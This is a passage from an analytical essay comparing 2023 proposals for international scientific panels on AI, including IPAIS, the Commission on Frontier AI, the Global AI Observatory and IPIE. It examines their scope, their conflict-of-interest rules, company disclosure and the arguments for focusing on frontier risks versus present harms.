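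The promise that scientists would lead and staff the panel is a better answer, because researchers who controlled the panel's agenda could have added subjects that the founders had left out. But the founders had already fixed the scope, and the proposal did not say who would pick the first members. One of Wei and colleagues' interviewees, from a European think tank, thought the earliest stage of making a law may matter most, because it settles what the draft looks like; the same is probably true of creating an institution.

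Four of the seven authors, Bremmer, Cuéllar, Matheny and Zelikow, had never run a technology company, but this only partly answers the objection. Matheny was a trustee of Anthropic at the time, and most of the panel's job description had appeared eight days earlier in an article by Suleyman and Schmidt alone. The Carnegie text repeats word for word their sentence saying the panel would "keep tabs on both technical and policy solutions".

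The strongest evidence against the objection is the list of questions Suleyman and Schmidt wanted the panel to answer, which included the technical specifications of each model. Companies had begun to keep such details to themselves. Interviewees told Wei and colleagues that OpenAI had disclosed less about GPT-4 than about its earlier models, at a time when publishing certain data was still normal in the industry. Someone trying to shield AI companies from scrutiny is unlikely to have asked for these specifications.

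### What companies choose to share

The panel could request technical specifications but not compel companies to provide them. A company could therefore influence a report without lying, by choosing what to hand over. Suppose a company runs 20 tests of whether its model helps a novice make a dangerous pathogen, and the model gives real help in three. The company sends the panel the other 17 results and withholds the three as commercially sensitive. The panel could check every result it received, find each one sound, and report that the evidence was reassuring.

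The same distortion can arise across an industry even if each company shares either all of its results or none. Companies with good results have more reason to share than companies with bad ones, so the panel's evidence would make the industry look better than it is.

Suleyman and Schmidt answered that the panel would create an expectation of sharing. There is a sound argument for this. Once everyone expects results, people take silence as a sign of bad news. A company with middling results then has a reason to publish, so that nobody mistakes it for the worst, and companies with weaker results come under the same pressure in turn. But this works only for tests that outsiders know about. A panel would notice if a company withheld its score on a well-known benchmark, but it would not know that an unannounced internal test existed.

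This kind of control over information came up in nine of the 17 interviews in Wei and colleagues' study. Besides the missing details about GPT-4, interviewees mentioned that companies were secretive about training data, claimed not to know their data suppliers' labour practices, and publicised hand-picked examples of responsible use.

In June 2024, current and former employees of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind made the same point in an open letter, covered in Computer Weekly's *AI firms can’t be trusted to voluntarily share risk information*. They wrote that AI companies know a great deal they have not published about what their systems can and cannot do, how well their safeguards work and how serious the risks are. The companies had only weak duties to tell governments any of this and no duty to tell civil society groups, and the signatories did not trust all of them to volunteer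 it. They added that companies had strong financial incentives to avoid oversight, that special corporate governance structures were not enough to change this, and that broad confidentiality agreements kept employees from speaking out.

OpenAI replied that it had an anonymous hotline for employees' concerns and a safety committee that included board members. It also said that it had been among the first in the industry to call for regulation, and that it had to protect confidential technology from malicious actors. Anthropic and DeepMind did not respond to Computer Weekly. The letter carries more weight than most outside criticism because its signatories had worked at the companies. It came less than two weeks after 16 companies had made a public show of goodwill by signing voluntary safety commitments at a summit in Seoul.

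The Carnegie text calls for analysis free of "commercial bias", but this does not solve this problem because it applies only to how the panel analyzes the evidence. Even an impartial panel will reach a misleading conclusion if it works from a selective set of results.

Much of the expertise does sit inside companies, as Wei and colleagues accept. They call some industry participation inevitable and desirable, especially where it gives regulators a better view of the technology. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) warns that policymakers who know how little they understand turn to the people who do, and in AI those people mostly work for dominant companies with interests of their own. The companies' expertise is a good reason to take evidence from them, but not a reason to let them decide which evidence to give.

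Legislators have since reduced the reliance on companies' goodwill. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), signed in September 2025, requires the largest developers to publish their frameworks for managing catastrophic risks and to report critical safety incidents to the state. The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and give regulators technical documentation on request. A panel starting work today could compare the published frameworks and would know if a company had failed to produce one, whereas in 2023 it would have had to rely on each company's voluntary cooperation.

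The laws only partly solve the problem of selection. Confidential documents go to officials in California and Brussels, and an international panel would have no automatic right to see them. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* also points out that both laws leave the methods of risk assessment largely undefined. The EU's code of practice for these models calls for "state of the art" methods without specifying them, and specialists disagree about which methods qualify. A company that has to disclose an assessment can still choose the method most likely to give a reassuring result.

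Participants in that workshop suggested two further ways to get the information. One was to protect companies from legal liability if they disclose a risk before they have fixed it, since a company that expects a lawsuit has a strong reason to keep quiet. The other was to disclose in tiers, giving general findings to the public and sensitive details to trusted technical bodies. IPAIS could have been one of those bodies.

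### Facts first, rules later

A call for more research can also be a way to delay regulation. Suleyman and Schmidt's warning against over-regulation could be used that way, and the Carnegie text describes the panel's work as, at first, "a purely fact-finding exercise". Because AI changes quickly, a government that waits for a settled account of the facts may wait indefinitely. Meanwhile, companies can keep releasing models under the existing rules.

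Warnings about too much regulation are common in the industry's public arguments. *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, a June 2026 study by Birhane, Angius and colleagues, lists 27 mechanisms of capture and identifies 249 instances of them in 100 news articles. The arguments that most often accompanied these instances were that regulation stifles innovation, amounts to red tape and harms the national interest. The study describes what journalists reported and does not try to measure how much capture there is, so its findings are compatible with the more cautious view of Wei and colleagues' interviewees. Birhane, Angius and colleagues nonetheless want policymakers and the public to treat capture as an emergency.

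Suleyman and Schmidt made none of those three arguments. They objected to uninformed regulation, and dismissed calls to "simply press on" as just as simplistic as calls to "just regulate". Their caution has some merit. *Law Proofing the Future* warns that lawmakers who rush to act against a perceived technological threat may expose the public to regulatory capture, because the less they know, the more they rely on the industry. On that view, an independent source of facts would make capture harder.

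In August 2023, Suleyman proposed a stability board and an arms-control regime. His October proposal with Schmidt included neither, and presented the panel as a "measured and above all achievable next step". He may have wanted strong controls and thought a panel was all the summit could deliver, or he may have come to prefer a body that could not inconvenience his company. Nothing he and his co-authors published that autumn shows which.

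The argument about delay is more convincing against the *Financial Times* article than against the Carnegie proposal. The article made lawmakers' understanding a precondition of regulation. The Carnegie proposal left out the warning about over-regulating, and its seven authors expected the panel to work alongside national initiatives. The idea did not hold up legislators in practice either. The EU adopted its AI Act in 2024, and California adopted SB 53 in 2025.

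Lewis feared strict licensing that would protect the largest companies from competition, the classic form of regulatory capture in economics. Most of Wei and colleagues' interviewees worried instead about weak rules or none. Only three discussed companies using AI policy to affect competition, and one of them said that legal barriers to entry hardly matter when a single training run costs a billion dollars. If the majority was right, the risk with a panel like IPAIS was that governments would treat its existence as a substitute for legislation.

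### The missing conflict-of-interest rules

Several replies to the objection depend on the assumption that the panel could have kept its members' interests out of its findings. The Carnegie text included no rules to ensure this, so an investor in two AI companies could have joined the panel and helped write the assessment of those companies' models without disclosing the investments.

The month before the proposal appeared, Anthropic announced that its own trustees could have no financial interest in the company and would serve one-year terms. Amodei and Matheny both knew that arrangement first-hand, but the proposal they signed contained no similar rules for the panel. Even as a short summary, it had room for a sentence requiring members to declare their interests.

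The AI Accountability Lab's *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, by Birhane and colleagues, cites precedents from campaigns over tobacco, pharmaceuticals and oil, which called for a separation of public and private interests and for binding rules on how governments deal with industry. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* adds that no organisation should both provide services to a developer and audit it. It also raises the possibility of assigning evaluators at random, so that a developer cannot pick a friendly one.

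A ban on everyone with ties to the industry would be hard to apply. One of Wei and colleagues' interviewees compared AI to nuclear energy in the 1950s, when that field was new, and saw few credible leaders on AI policy without links to companies. Academics are not always independent either. Companies' influence over universities came up in ten of the 17 interviews. Universities often rely on companies for funding and for the computing power that research on large models requires. An AI ethics researcher recalled asking a small circle of strong critics of corporate influence at an academic conference how many had ever been affiliated with DeepMind, and a large share had.

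A workable rule would therefore have to separate roles instead of excluding people. Some of the workshop's participants proposed that developers first estimate the risks of their own systems, and that outside evaluators then test those estimates against independent information. IPAIS would also have needed staff who understood the industry well enough to recognise a conflict of interest. An interviewee told Wei and colleagues that US government ethics offices often lack that knowledge and so review AI and technology appointments less rigorously than appointments in older fields.

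A rule limited to shares and salaries would have missed at least one of the seven authors, Matheny. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* quotes Anthropic's explanation that he left the Trust to "preempt any potential conflicts of interest" with RAND's policy work. He had no money in Anthropic, but he was helping to oversee it while running RAND, which advised governments on AI.

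## The Commission on Frontier AI proposed by laboratory and university researchers

Three months before the IPAIS proposal, eleven researchers described a similar body, the Commission on Frontier AI, but were much less sure that it would work. Several of them also had ties to the industry. The lead author, Lewis Ho, worked at Google DeepMind, as did Joslyn Barnhart and Allan Dafoe. Miles Brundage worked at OpenAI, and Gillian Hadfield of the University of Toronto was an independent contractor there. The other six came from Columbia, Harvard, Stanford, Oxford (two) and Montréal. The last was Yoshua Bengio, who took charge of the International AI Safety Report later that year.

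Ho and colleagues presented the Commission as one of four possible institutions and did not claim that these four were the best. They also cited earlier calls for such a body, including one by Nicolas Miailhe in 2018.

### Sorting by function

Much of the debate in 2023 started from an existing organisation. People asked whether AI needed its own IPCC, its own CERN or its own atomic energy agency, and then argued about how well the comparison held. Ho and colleagues started from the work that might need doing across borders. They listed eight functions in two groups:

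- **Science and technology:** supporting safety research, building consensus on opportunities and risks, developing frontier AI, and giving more people access to it.
- **Rules:** setting safety standards, helping countries apply them, monitoring compliance, and controlling inputs such as computing power.

The researchers then asked which functions would serve each of four objectives: spreading beneficial technology, harmonising regulation, making AI development and use safe, and managing geopolitical risks. Building consensus was the only function they gave a plain "yes" for both spreading benefits and safety. They did not expect it to help with geopolitical risks, which they thought would be managed mainly through monitoring and control of inputs. A month later, Bremmer and Suleyman gave their panel a larger diplomatic role, which was to supply the facts for international negotiations.

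Finally, they looked at what existing bodies already did and grouped the functions into institutions that had some precedent. The Commission would build consensus. The other three would do the rest:

- An Advanced AI Governance Organization would set international safety standards, help countries apply them and perhaps monitor compliance.
- A Frontier AI Collaborative, run as a partnership between governments and companies, would acquire or develop advanced AI and distribute it to societies that lack it.
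- An AI Safety Project would give leading researchers the computing power and model access to do technical safety research on a large scale, as CERN does for physics.

With this method, one can agree that governments need a shared assessment without agreeing to copy the IPCC. Functions can also move from one institution to another. Ho and colleagues thought the Commission and the Safety Project were an obvious pair, since the Commission could do its own research or the Project could start summarising the evidence. In October, Mustafa Suleyman and Eric Schmidt ruled out primary research for their panel because they thought it would create conflicts of interest. Their worry is reasonable, but a panel has a stronger case for doing some research itself when there is little published work to assess.

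A list of functions doesn't settle who would join an institution or pay for it, and Ho and his co-authors left open whether any of the four institutions should be new or grow out of an existing organisation. Microsoft's *Global Governance* (2024), a book that followed an October 2023 workshop on bodies such as the IPCC, also focuses on functions, and building scientific consensus is one of the four it lists. Brad Smith, the company's president, and Natasha Crampton, its chief responsible AI officer, write in the foreword that the choice of analogy matters less than the functions AI needs.

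### Governments at the top, scientists in the working groups

The Commission would be intergovernmental. Ho and colleagues named the IPCC, IPBES and the Montreal Protocol's scientific panel on ozone depletion as precedents. They wanted the Commission to assess benefits as well as risks. Their sample topics were ways to use AI for sustainable development, the effect of regulation on innovation, the distribution of benefits, and capabilities with both peaceful and harmful uses. Reports on what they could gain from AI would give countries without an AI industry more reason to take part in the Commission than in IPAIS.

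The researchers gave two main reasons for creating the commission. First, experts disagreed, and the disagreement might get worse as AI had more and larger effects. They cited the Center for AI Safety's statement on extinction and a *Nature* editorial from the following month, headlined "Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today", as an example. Second, they thought some dangers might require international action before they materialised, which is hard to prepare without a widely accepted account of where the technology is heading.

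The main decision-making bodies would ideally represent a broad range of regions, and the working groups would consist mainly of scientists. A "clear buffer" would separate the experts from the policymakers. Policymakers act on their states' political and economic interests, which would pull the findings in different directions. For instance, a country that exports AI might want a mild account of its risks, while a country that fears dependence on foreign companies might want a severe one. The division between decision-making bodies and working groups is the only part of the buffer that the paper describes.

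IPAIS would have avoided this problem by leaving governments out. Ho and colleagues included governments and suggested that the Commission could adopt the IPCC's line-by-line approval of key documents if legitimacy was its main concern. They also suggested adopting the IPCC's rule that reports be policy-relevant but not policy-prescriptive.

The paper proposes a buffer against governments, but nothing to separate the Commission's experts from the interests of their employers. It calls for experts "who work at the cutting edge of technological development", and in 2023 many such experts worked for AI companies. With five of its eleven authors linked to Google DeepMind or OpenAI, the paper is open to the objection that critics later made to IPAIS. The objection is weaker here because governments would run the Commission and the paper does not promise to protect companies' intellectual property.

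#### A shared vocabulary

Ho and colleagues suggested that the Commission begin with a "Conceptual Framework", as IPBES had done. Such a framework defines the main terms and explains how they relate, so that authors can fit findings from separate fields into one assessment. Research on AI risk is spread across computer security, machine learning, economics, biology and law, and specialists in these fields often use the same word for different things. IPBES needed to combine research on ecosystems with research on the people who depend on them, and Sandra Díaz and colleagues set out its framework in 2015.

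The field of AI still lacks a common vocabulary. In the International AI Safety Report, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) use "systemic risks" for risks that come from the widespread use of AI across society, such as job losses. They warn that the EU's AI Act uses the same term for the risk of large-scale harm from general-purpose models. Without that warning, an official who read both documents could easily think they were about the same problem.

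### Why the authors doubted their own proposal

Ho and colleagues found "a relative lack of existing scientific research on the risks of advanced AI", which would leave the Commission with little to assess. For comparison, they noted that the IPCC's 2021 report drew on 14,000 papers. They suggested that the Commission could draw more researchers to the subject by holding conferences and workshops and publishing research agendas.

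The lack of research would also make the Commission easier to politicise. If it followed the IPCC, member states would nominate the experts, but AI had no equivalent of climate science to protect those experts' work from political interests. A climate scientist who is nominated by an oil-exporting government and shares its outlook still has to deal with decades of temperature records and a large body of published work, and colleagues will object if a draft ignores them. But suppose that in 2023 one government had nominated an AI expert who thought talk of catastrophe was absurd, and another had nominated one who thought catastrophe was likely. Each could have cited eminent researchers, and no established body of results could have settled their disagreement. The panel's conclusions would have depended heavily on who got a seat.

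Governments are more likely to trust a panel that includes their own experts, but Ho and colleagues warned that broad political representation could make it even harder to solve the scientific problems and reach a meaningful consensus. They also doubted that a formal body could keep up with the technology. Less institutionalised advisory panels might respond faster but would carry less political authority. They concluded that the Commission's aim was worthwhile in most circumstances, but that the Commission might not be able to build scientific consensus effectively.

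The IPAIS text contains no such warning. Suleyman and colleagues expected their panel to advance a "state-of-the-art, actionable scientific consensus" on safety and security. The two differ partly because the IPAIS proposal was a short pitch, while Ho and his co-authors were comparing institutions in a research paper.

Suleyman and colleagues focused much of their proposal on getting companies to share what they already knew, while Ho and his co-authors saw a bigger obstacle in what nobody knew yet. A confidentiality agreement can get a panel an unpublished test result, but no company in 2023 had a reliable method for predicting what its future models would do. The IPAIS proposal partly allowed for this, since the panel would also identify questions for further research and build a community of scientists. Even so, Suleyman and colleagues assumed the panel could reach a consensus, while Ho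 and his co-authors recognized that it might not.

### How far the research has grown

The reference lists of the *International AI Safety Report* give a rough measure of how much research an assessment body can now draw on. The first full edition (Bengio, 2025) lists 1,366 references, and the 2026 edition lists 1,451. This 6% increase probably understates the growth in research, because the 2026 edition no longer covers bias, privacy, copyright and environmental impacts.

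Of the 87 references numbered 140 to 226 in the 2026 edition, which mostly concern what AI systems can do and how they may develop, 77 date from 2024 or 2025. Most of this material did not exist when Ho and his co-authors called the research thin, although writers on a fast-moving subject would favor recent work anyway.

Both totals are only about a tenth of the IPCC's 14,000. That comparison exaggerates the gap, because a larger team can read and cite more. The IPCC report cited about 60 publications for each of its 234 authors, and the 2026 edition cited fewer than 50 for each member of its writing team of more than 30. However, the AI report's list includes some research that isn't about AI, such as a study of strengthening bridges and another of the market for pneumococcal vaccines, which the writers used in a chapter on how societies withstand shocks.

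#### Peer review

The list gives a journal or conference for 26 of the same 87 references. Another 35 are preprints, which researchers post online without waiting for peer review. The other 26 are mostly reports, blog posts and datasets from companies and research organisations.

Many preprints pass review later. In *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (2026), a study of the evidence cited in public comments to regulators, 401 of 921 cited preprints (43.5%) had since appeared in a peer-reviewed venue. The study mentions a rate of up to 66% for computer science preprints and attributes the gap to recent preprints having had little time to be published. Businesses were no more or less likely than other commenters to rely on preprints.

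A panel that accepted only peer-reviewed work would miss a lot of relevant material. *AI Safety for Everyone* (2025), a review limited to peer-reviewed research, acknowledges that this limit excludes a significant part of the field, including discussions on forums such as LessWrong and the AI Alignment Forum. Such a panel would also exclude the newest information held by companies, a drawback that the Carnegie Endowment (2024) has pointed out.

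In 2025, Bengio and his fellow experts accepted sources that had not been peer-reviewed, looking instead for work that made an original contribution, explained its methods and their limits, dealt with objections in good faith and had influenced other scientists. These criteria are sensible, but they leave more of the checking to the report's writers than the IPCC's preference for peer-reviewed papers does.

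#### Company research

The 2026 edition puts an asterisk beside every source that was published by a for-profit AI company or has more than half its authors working at such companies. The share of sources with an asterisk varies widely between parts of the list.

| Main subject | References | Industry-affiliated |
|---|---|---|
| Examples of AI systems (1–39) | 39 | 31 (79%) |
| Capabilities and forecasts (140–226) | 87 | 27 (31%) |
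| Societal resilience (1356–1451) | 96 | 8 (8%) |

These three stretches are not a random sample, so they don't give a figure for the whole report, but they suggest where an assessment depends on companies. A developer usually writes the main technical document about its own model, while outsiders can study how a society copes with AI without the developer's help. The asterisk also misses some company involvement, since a paper with two company employees among five authors does not get one. More research has therefore not removed the risk that companies select the evidence, particularly on the newest models.

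#### Where the evidence is still weak

Bengio and colleagues call the evidence on emerging risks "uneven". They find robust evidence on harms from AI-generated media and on cybersecurity vulnerabilities, but they have to rely more on modelling, laboratory studies and theory for risks that may come with future capabilities.

The protection that Ho and his co-authors found missing in 2023 therefore exists today only for some subjects. If a government nominated an expert to deny that criminals use AI in cyberattacks, other members could answer with documented cases. An expert nominated to dismiss the danger of losing control of AI, or to declare it imminent, would be much harder to refute.

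The evidence also goes out of date quickly. Work on the 2025 edition ended on 5 December 2024. Before it came out in January, OpenAI announced test results for its o3 model, and Bengio had to add a note about them. The results included a breakthrough on a test of abstract reasoning that many experts, including Bengio, had until recently thought out of reach. The 2026 edition covers evidence published before December 2025, so it leaves out all models released since then.

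In July 2026 Bengio, by then also a co-chair of the UN Scientific Panel on AI, said that AI capabilities were "outpacing both scientific understanding and governments' ability to adapt", as Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026) reported. The panel warned that governments that wait for clear evidence may lose their chance to act. Three years earlier, Bengio and his co-authors had wanted a Commission partly because some dangers might require action before they materialised, but doubted that it could reach consensus in time.

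## The Global AI Observatory and the argument for a wider scope

In July 2023, Ho and colleagues feared that a panel on advanced AI would find too little research to assess. The same month, six other researchers proposed the Global AI Observatory (GAIO), which would collect much of its own evidence. It would also study how AI was affecting jobs, schools, health care and the media, subjects that the IPAIS proposal, published in October, left to other forums.

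### What the observatory would do

The Carnegie Council for Ethics in International Affairs, which is separate from the Carnegie Endowment, published *The Case for a Global AI Observatory (GAIO), 2023* (Mulgan, Malone and colleagues, 2023). Geoff Mulgan of University College London and Thomas Malone of MIT both work on collective intelligence, the study of how large groups can pool what they know. Their four co-authors came from the Collective Intelligence Project, the Metagovernance Project and the Cooperative AI Foundation. None of the six ran an AI company, though Divya Siddarth had a post in the office of Microsoft's chief technology officer, according to the author's note to a longer essay on the observatory that she and Mulgan wrote for the magazine *Noema*.

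Mulgan and colleagues argued that governments cannot sensibly regulate what they do not understand, and that developers kept much of the most important work secret. National governments, companies and the OECD each collected some figures, but nobody combined them. The observatory would combine them through six activities.

The Global AI Observatory would begin with a worldwide database of AI incidents. Each entry would follow the same format and record the system's purpose, how people were using it, and details of its training and testing. The plan's main example is an incident in which AI helps someone create a dangerous pathogen. Mulgan and Siddarth added a more ordinary example, Rotterdam's trouble with an algorithm used in welfare payments. A shared record might also help rival states avoid misreading each other in an AI arms race.

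The second activity was a registry of the AI systems with the largest social and economic effects. Singapore already had a registry, and the UK government was considering one. Mulgan and colleagues would select systems by the number of people affected, the hours people spent with them and how much was at stake. They did not say how to weigh these measures. A video app's recommendation algorithm would score highly on people and hours, while an algorithm that stops welfare payments would affect fewer people but could leave them without an income. A powerful model that a company had not yet released would score close to zero on the first two measures, so the registry might miss the systems that the IPAIS proposal warned about.

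The database and the registry would be most useful together. Suppose the database held 40 complaints about each of two systems for checking benefit claims. If the registry showed that one system had handled a million claims and the other 10,000, officials would know that the second drew 100 times as many complaints per claim. But the plan did not specify who would have to report incidents, and organisations rarely report their own failures voluntarily.

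Third, the observatory would collect basic facts about the industry, such as how much companies were spending, where, and on which uses. Much of this information existed but was scattered, and investment was hard to trace. Fourth, working groups would study fields including labour markets, education, the media and health care. They would gather and interpret data and make forecasts, for example about how language models would change demand for certain skills. They would measure benefits as well as harms, so a report could present the economic value of AI products alongside the effects of AI-driven social media on mental health and political polarisation.

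The fifth activity goes well beyond what the IPCC does. The observatory could offer governments policy options and write model laws for them to adapt, drawing on the experience of the International Atomic Energy Agency. This is hard to reconcile with the plan's stated "sharp focus on facts and analysis more than prescription". Whoever drafts a model law has to decide what to forbid and who is liable, and a ministry with few lawyers might adopt the draft unchanged. *The world needs a global AI observatory*, a shorter version that Mulgan, Malone and colleagues wrote for MIT's business school, leaves out the model laws and the shared data but keeps the other four activities.

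The last item was an annual report on the state of AI, with predictions and scenarios for technologies likely to come into use in the next two to three years. Mulgan and colleagues knew that the IPCC's pace would not suit AI, so they also proposed quick assessments of new developments between reports. They wanted thousands of scientists and citizens to contribute observations, which they considered essential for spotting new abilities in AI systems. They were recommending the methods of their own field, and did not explain how the staff would check so many contributions.

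### Members, contributors and whistleblowers

The observatory's members would include governments, scientific bodies and universities, "among others", which could include companies. Members would nominate the contributors, as governments and observer organisations do for the IPCC. The selection would have to cover a range of disciplines and world regions and be as open as possible, to limit "both real and perceived conflicts of interest". Openness is weaker than a ban, because someone who had consulted for a company that sells language models could still write the chapter on them, though readers might learn of the connection. The IPAIS proposal did not include even this commitment to openness.

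Mulgan and colleagues wanted the observatory to have formal links with UNESCO, the International Telecommunication Union and two other international bodies, but did not say that the UN should run it. They thought the UN had responded to digital technology by creating committees and panels, often with grand titles and generally with little effect. They did not say who else would host the observatory or who would fund it.

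The observatory might also encourage employees of AI companies to report harmful or illegal conduct, using methods like what the authors called the US government's "generous incentives". Some US schemes pay informants a share of any resulting fines. The observatory could not impose fines, so it would have to pay rewards from its own budget.

This is nearly the opposite of Suleyman and colleagues' promise to protect companies' intellectual property. Mulgan and colleagues wrote that "the age of self-governance is now over" and that companies had to accept that their "attempts at controlling the agenda" would not last. Each approach would gather information the other would miss. A company that trusts a panel may explain an unreleased model to it in depth, while an employee may reveal a test result that the company withheld. One body would struggle to do both, because a company is unlikely to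 confide in an organisation that pays the company's staff to inform on it.

Mulgan and colleagues also wanted their body to have governments as members, as the IPCC does, while Mustafa Suleyman and Eric Schmidt wanted theirs to adopt the IPCC's ban on original research and policy proposals.

### Two broader panels from May 2023

In a May 2023 *Nature* article, Joseph Bak-Coleman, James Mickens, Zeynep Tufekci and their co-authors proposed a broader scope than Mulgan's group, calling for an intergovernmental panel on digital technologies as a whole. One advantage of this scope is that nobody has to decide whether a system counts as AI. If a social network's ranking system harms teenagers, the panel could study it whether it runs on a neural network or a simple formula.

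*Create an IPCC-like body to harness benefits and combat harms*, a notice from the Berkman Klein Center, the Harvard research centre that Mickens directed, quotes the *Nature* article on how the panel would deal with secrecy. The panel would represent the interests of UN member states and identify where "current levels of transparency are not generating sufficient insight". Regulators might then require more openness and auditing. If platforms refused to release data on what they recommend to children, for example, the panel could specify which data it needed and a regulator could order the platforms to provide them. This approach depends on regulators acting. In the same situation, Suleyman and Schmidt would have had their panel rely on whatever was public.

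Researchers launched another broad body that same month, the International Panel on the Information Environment (IPIE), which still exists. Sheldon Himelfarb, head of the advocacy organisation PeaceTech Lab, had outlined the idea at a Nobel Foundation event in 2021. According to IPIE (2023), the panel would assess threats to the world's information environment, such as manipulation and algorithmic bias, and evaluate policy responses. It started with more than 200 researchers from 55 countries and registered as a non-governmental organisation in Zurich. Steven Lee Myers reported in *The New York Times* that the panel was avoiding a governmental role, at least for now.

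#### Industry members and money

IPIE's founders did not want direct ties to industry or control by member states. On its *Join Us* page, IPIE invites academic researchers to become affiliates, who may then serve on its scientific panels. Its *Membership Committee* page lists industry representatives among the people whose expertise the committee draws on. Companies can therefore contribute expertise while academics do the assessing. However, neither page explicitly bans company employees.

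IPIE gets most of its money from foundations. Its *Transparency & Accountability* page, last updated in October 2025, lists the Carnegie, Ford, Knight and Oak foundations as leading funders. IPIE publishes the share of its income that each funder provides, plans its budget five years ahead and has an outside auditor check its accounts. All income must comply with a funding policy, but the page does not mention whether that policy bars money from technology companies. None of the funders it names is a technology company, though the Hewlett Foundation's wealth came from one.

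Foundations can also influence what researchers study by funding particular subjects, even if they have no say in the findings. In December 2024 the Knight Foundation gave $750,000 towards a three-year programme that included a new panel on digital literacy (IPIE, 2024).

#### What IPIE has produced

By 2026 IPIE had more than 500 affiliated experts in 75 countries. Its panels include ones on climate information, child protection on social media, standards for AI audits, and the use of AI in peacebuilding. Like the IPCC, it publishes "synthesis reports" and "summaries for policymakers", but no government approves IPIE's wording.

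For the IPIE's first two studies, researchers reviewed 4,798 peer-reviewed publications on misleading information on social media. Myers reported that they found the best evidence for labelling disputed content and publishing corrections. The evidence was much less certain for two popular remedies, pressing platforms to take content down and teaching people media literacy. The researchers concluded only that there was not enough evidence that literacy programmes work, not that they fail. A government can use this finding when deciding whether to spend money on a national programme.

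In 2025 IPIE assessed the role of AI in 50 elections around the world. It also reviewed research on climate misinformation. The main conclusion of its *Facts, Fakes, and Climate Science* is that corporations, governments and political parties intentionally spread misleading accounts of climate change. Digital Watch's *Social media owners, politicians, and governments top threats to online news trust* describes another IPIE report, in which researchers surveyed 412 experts and identified social media owners, politicians and governments as the main threats to trustworthy online news.

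Government delegates would probably not approve either conclusion in a line-by-line review. IPIE could publish them because it answers to no government. For the same reason, governments have made no commitment to consider its reports or act on them.

### The case for frontier risks alone

Supporters of a narrow panel thought there was little time. In July 2023 Dario Amodei told the US Senate that within two to three years, AI systems would likely enable many more people to carry out large-scale biological attacks. Anyone who shared that expectation had good reason to spend a new panel's first years on that risk. A pandemic also could not be undone, whereas a court can restore a welfare payment that an algorithm wrongly stopped.

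A narrow panel could probably also publish faster. Specialists with access to a new model can test within weeks whether it helps people write malicious code. The effects of AI on wages or children's mental health take years to appear, and researchers then have to separate them from the effects of everything else that changed in those years. Amy Orben, who studies digital technology and mental health at the University of Cambridge, has complained that scientists lack "the basic tools to produce good quality evidence quickly" about the technology industry. Young Mie Kim, who helped lead IPIE's work on research methods, told Myers that climate scientists find it easier to agree on concepts and tools than researchers in the social sciences and humanities do. A broad panel that publishes all its findings in one report has to wait until the slowest chapter is finished.

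Some of the best evidence that a wide scope is hard to manage came from its advocates. Mulgan and Siddarth listed eight kinds of harm, eight areas of life and eight types of government response, and pictured them as the three dimensions of a cube in which each of the 512 cells might need separate treatment. They wanted to show that no single solution would be adequate, but an annual report could not cover that many combinations. The observatory's staff would have to choose which to cover, and companies, unions and governments would all have views on the choice.

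The International Science Council's *A framework for evaluating rapidly developing digital and related technologies* (2023) has the same problem. The Council, which brings together more than 240 scientific organisations, considered running an assessment itself but decided that a checklist would be more useful. Its draft lists more than 60 criteria, including loneliness, reserve banks, energy use and human evolution, and advises users to examine them all without prioritising any. A regulator can use such a list to make sure it has overlooked nothing, but the list doesn't help a panel decide what to work on first.

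Finally, a small group of specialists in one subject can check each other's work. On a broader panel of similar size, a labour economist might be the only member able to judge the chapter on jobs. This advantage was limited in 2023 because specialists in frontier risks had few published results to check. A broader panel would probably have had much more to assess, since IPIE reviewed thousands of papers on misleading information alone.

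### The case for a wider remit

On 30 October 2023, two days before the Bletchley Park summit, more than 100 organisations, experts and campaigners published an open letter to Rishi Sunak, then the UK's prime minister. Connected by Data, a campaign group, coordinated the letter with Open Rights Group and the TUC, the federation of British trade unions, and announced it in *AI Summit is dominated by Big Tech and a “missed opportunity”* (Cantwell-Corn, 2023). The signatories included Amnesty International, Mozilla and the AFL-CIO, the largest American union federation.

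They objected that the summit was "overly focused on speculation about the remote 'existential risks'" of frontier systems. They wrote that AI was already harming millions of people. Algorithms were getting workers fired and penalizing loan applicants for their postcode. Police were using discredited methods to predict crime, and some governments were using biometric surveillance to control people.

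The letter is about the summit and does not mention IPAIS, and it contains no figures on how common these harms were. But its signatories included unions representing tens of millions of workers, so they had a better claim than most participants in the debate to speak for people affected by automated decisions. Mulgan and Siddarth mentioned cases in which the harm had grown into a political crisis. In 2020 a scandal over welfare payments shook the Dutch government, and students marched in London against an algorithm. Neither case involved anything like a frontier model, so an assessment restricted to frontier AI would have missed both.

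The signatories also wrote that dealing with present harms would "lay the foundations for managing future risks". This is plausible for some parts of regulation. A government that can investigate why an algorithm rejected a loan application has learned to demand records from a company and to employ people who can understand them, and it would need both abilities to investigate a more dangerous system. The claim is less convincing for the science, because studying loan decisions does not show researchers how to detect a model that can help design a virus.

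Many of these harms come from governments. Abby Burke of Open Rights Group said that public bodies in the UK were already using AI in ways that exposed people to "error and bias on a massive scale". Amnesty International argued that states often present AI systems as technical fixes when the real aim is to cut costs, at the expense of marginalised people. A wide remit therefore creates a conflict of interest for any panel with governments as members, including Mulgan's observatory. A welfare ministry has as much interest in a mild chapter on welfare algorithms as an AI company has in one on its models. The proposal's rule on openness covers the people who write the reports, but not the governments that nominate some of them.

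#### The priorities of poorer countries

A country without AI companies may worry more about missing the benefits of AI than about frontier models. The Strategist's *Unlocking AI’s potential for all through global collaboration* warns of an "AI divide" and treats wider access to education and health care as no less important than protection from misuse. A health ministry in a country with too few doctors needs to know whether a diagnostic system trained on European patients works on patients there. It would find the answer in a good working group report on health care, but not in an assessment of cyberweapons.

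Poorer countries would suffer at least as much as rich ones from an engineered pandemic, so they have an interest in frontier risks too. But they have few officials and scientists, and if they can send experts to only one international panel, they will probably choose the one that addresses their daily problems. The narrow scope of IPAIS would therefore have made it harder to recruit experts from these countries.

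#### Whether distant dangers suit large companies

The open letter's signatories described frontier systems as the work of "the very same corporations who now seek to shape the rules". Mulgan and colleagues complained that "wild claims of existential risk" had distracted politicians and the media, and that few people felt confident enough to challenge the largest companies. Amnesty warned against "alarmist narratives". All three suspected that talk of future catastrophe drew attention away from what companies were already doing with AI, and Amnesty suspected the same about states.

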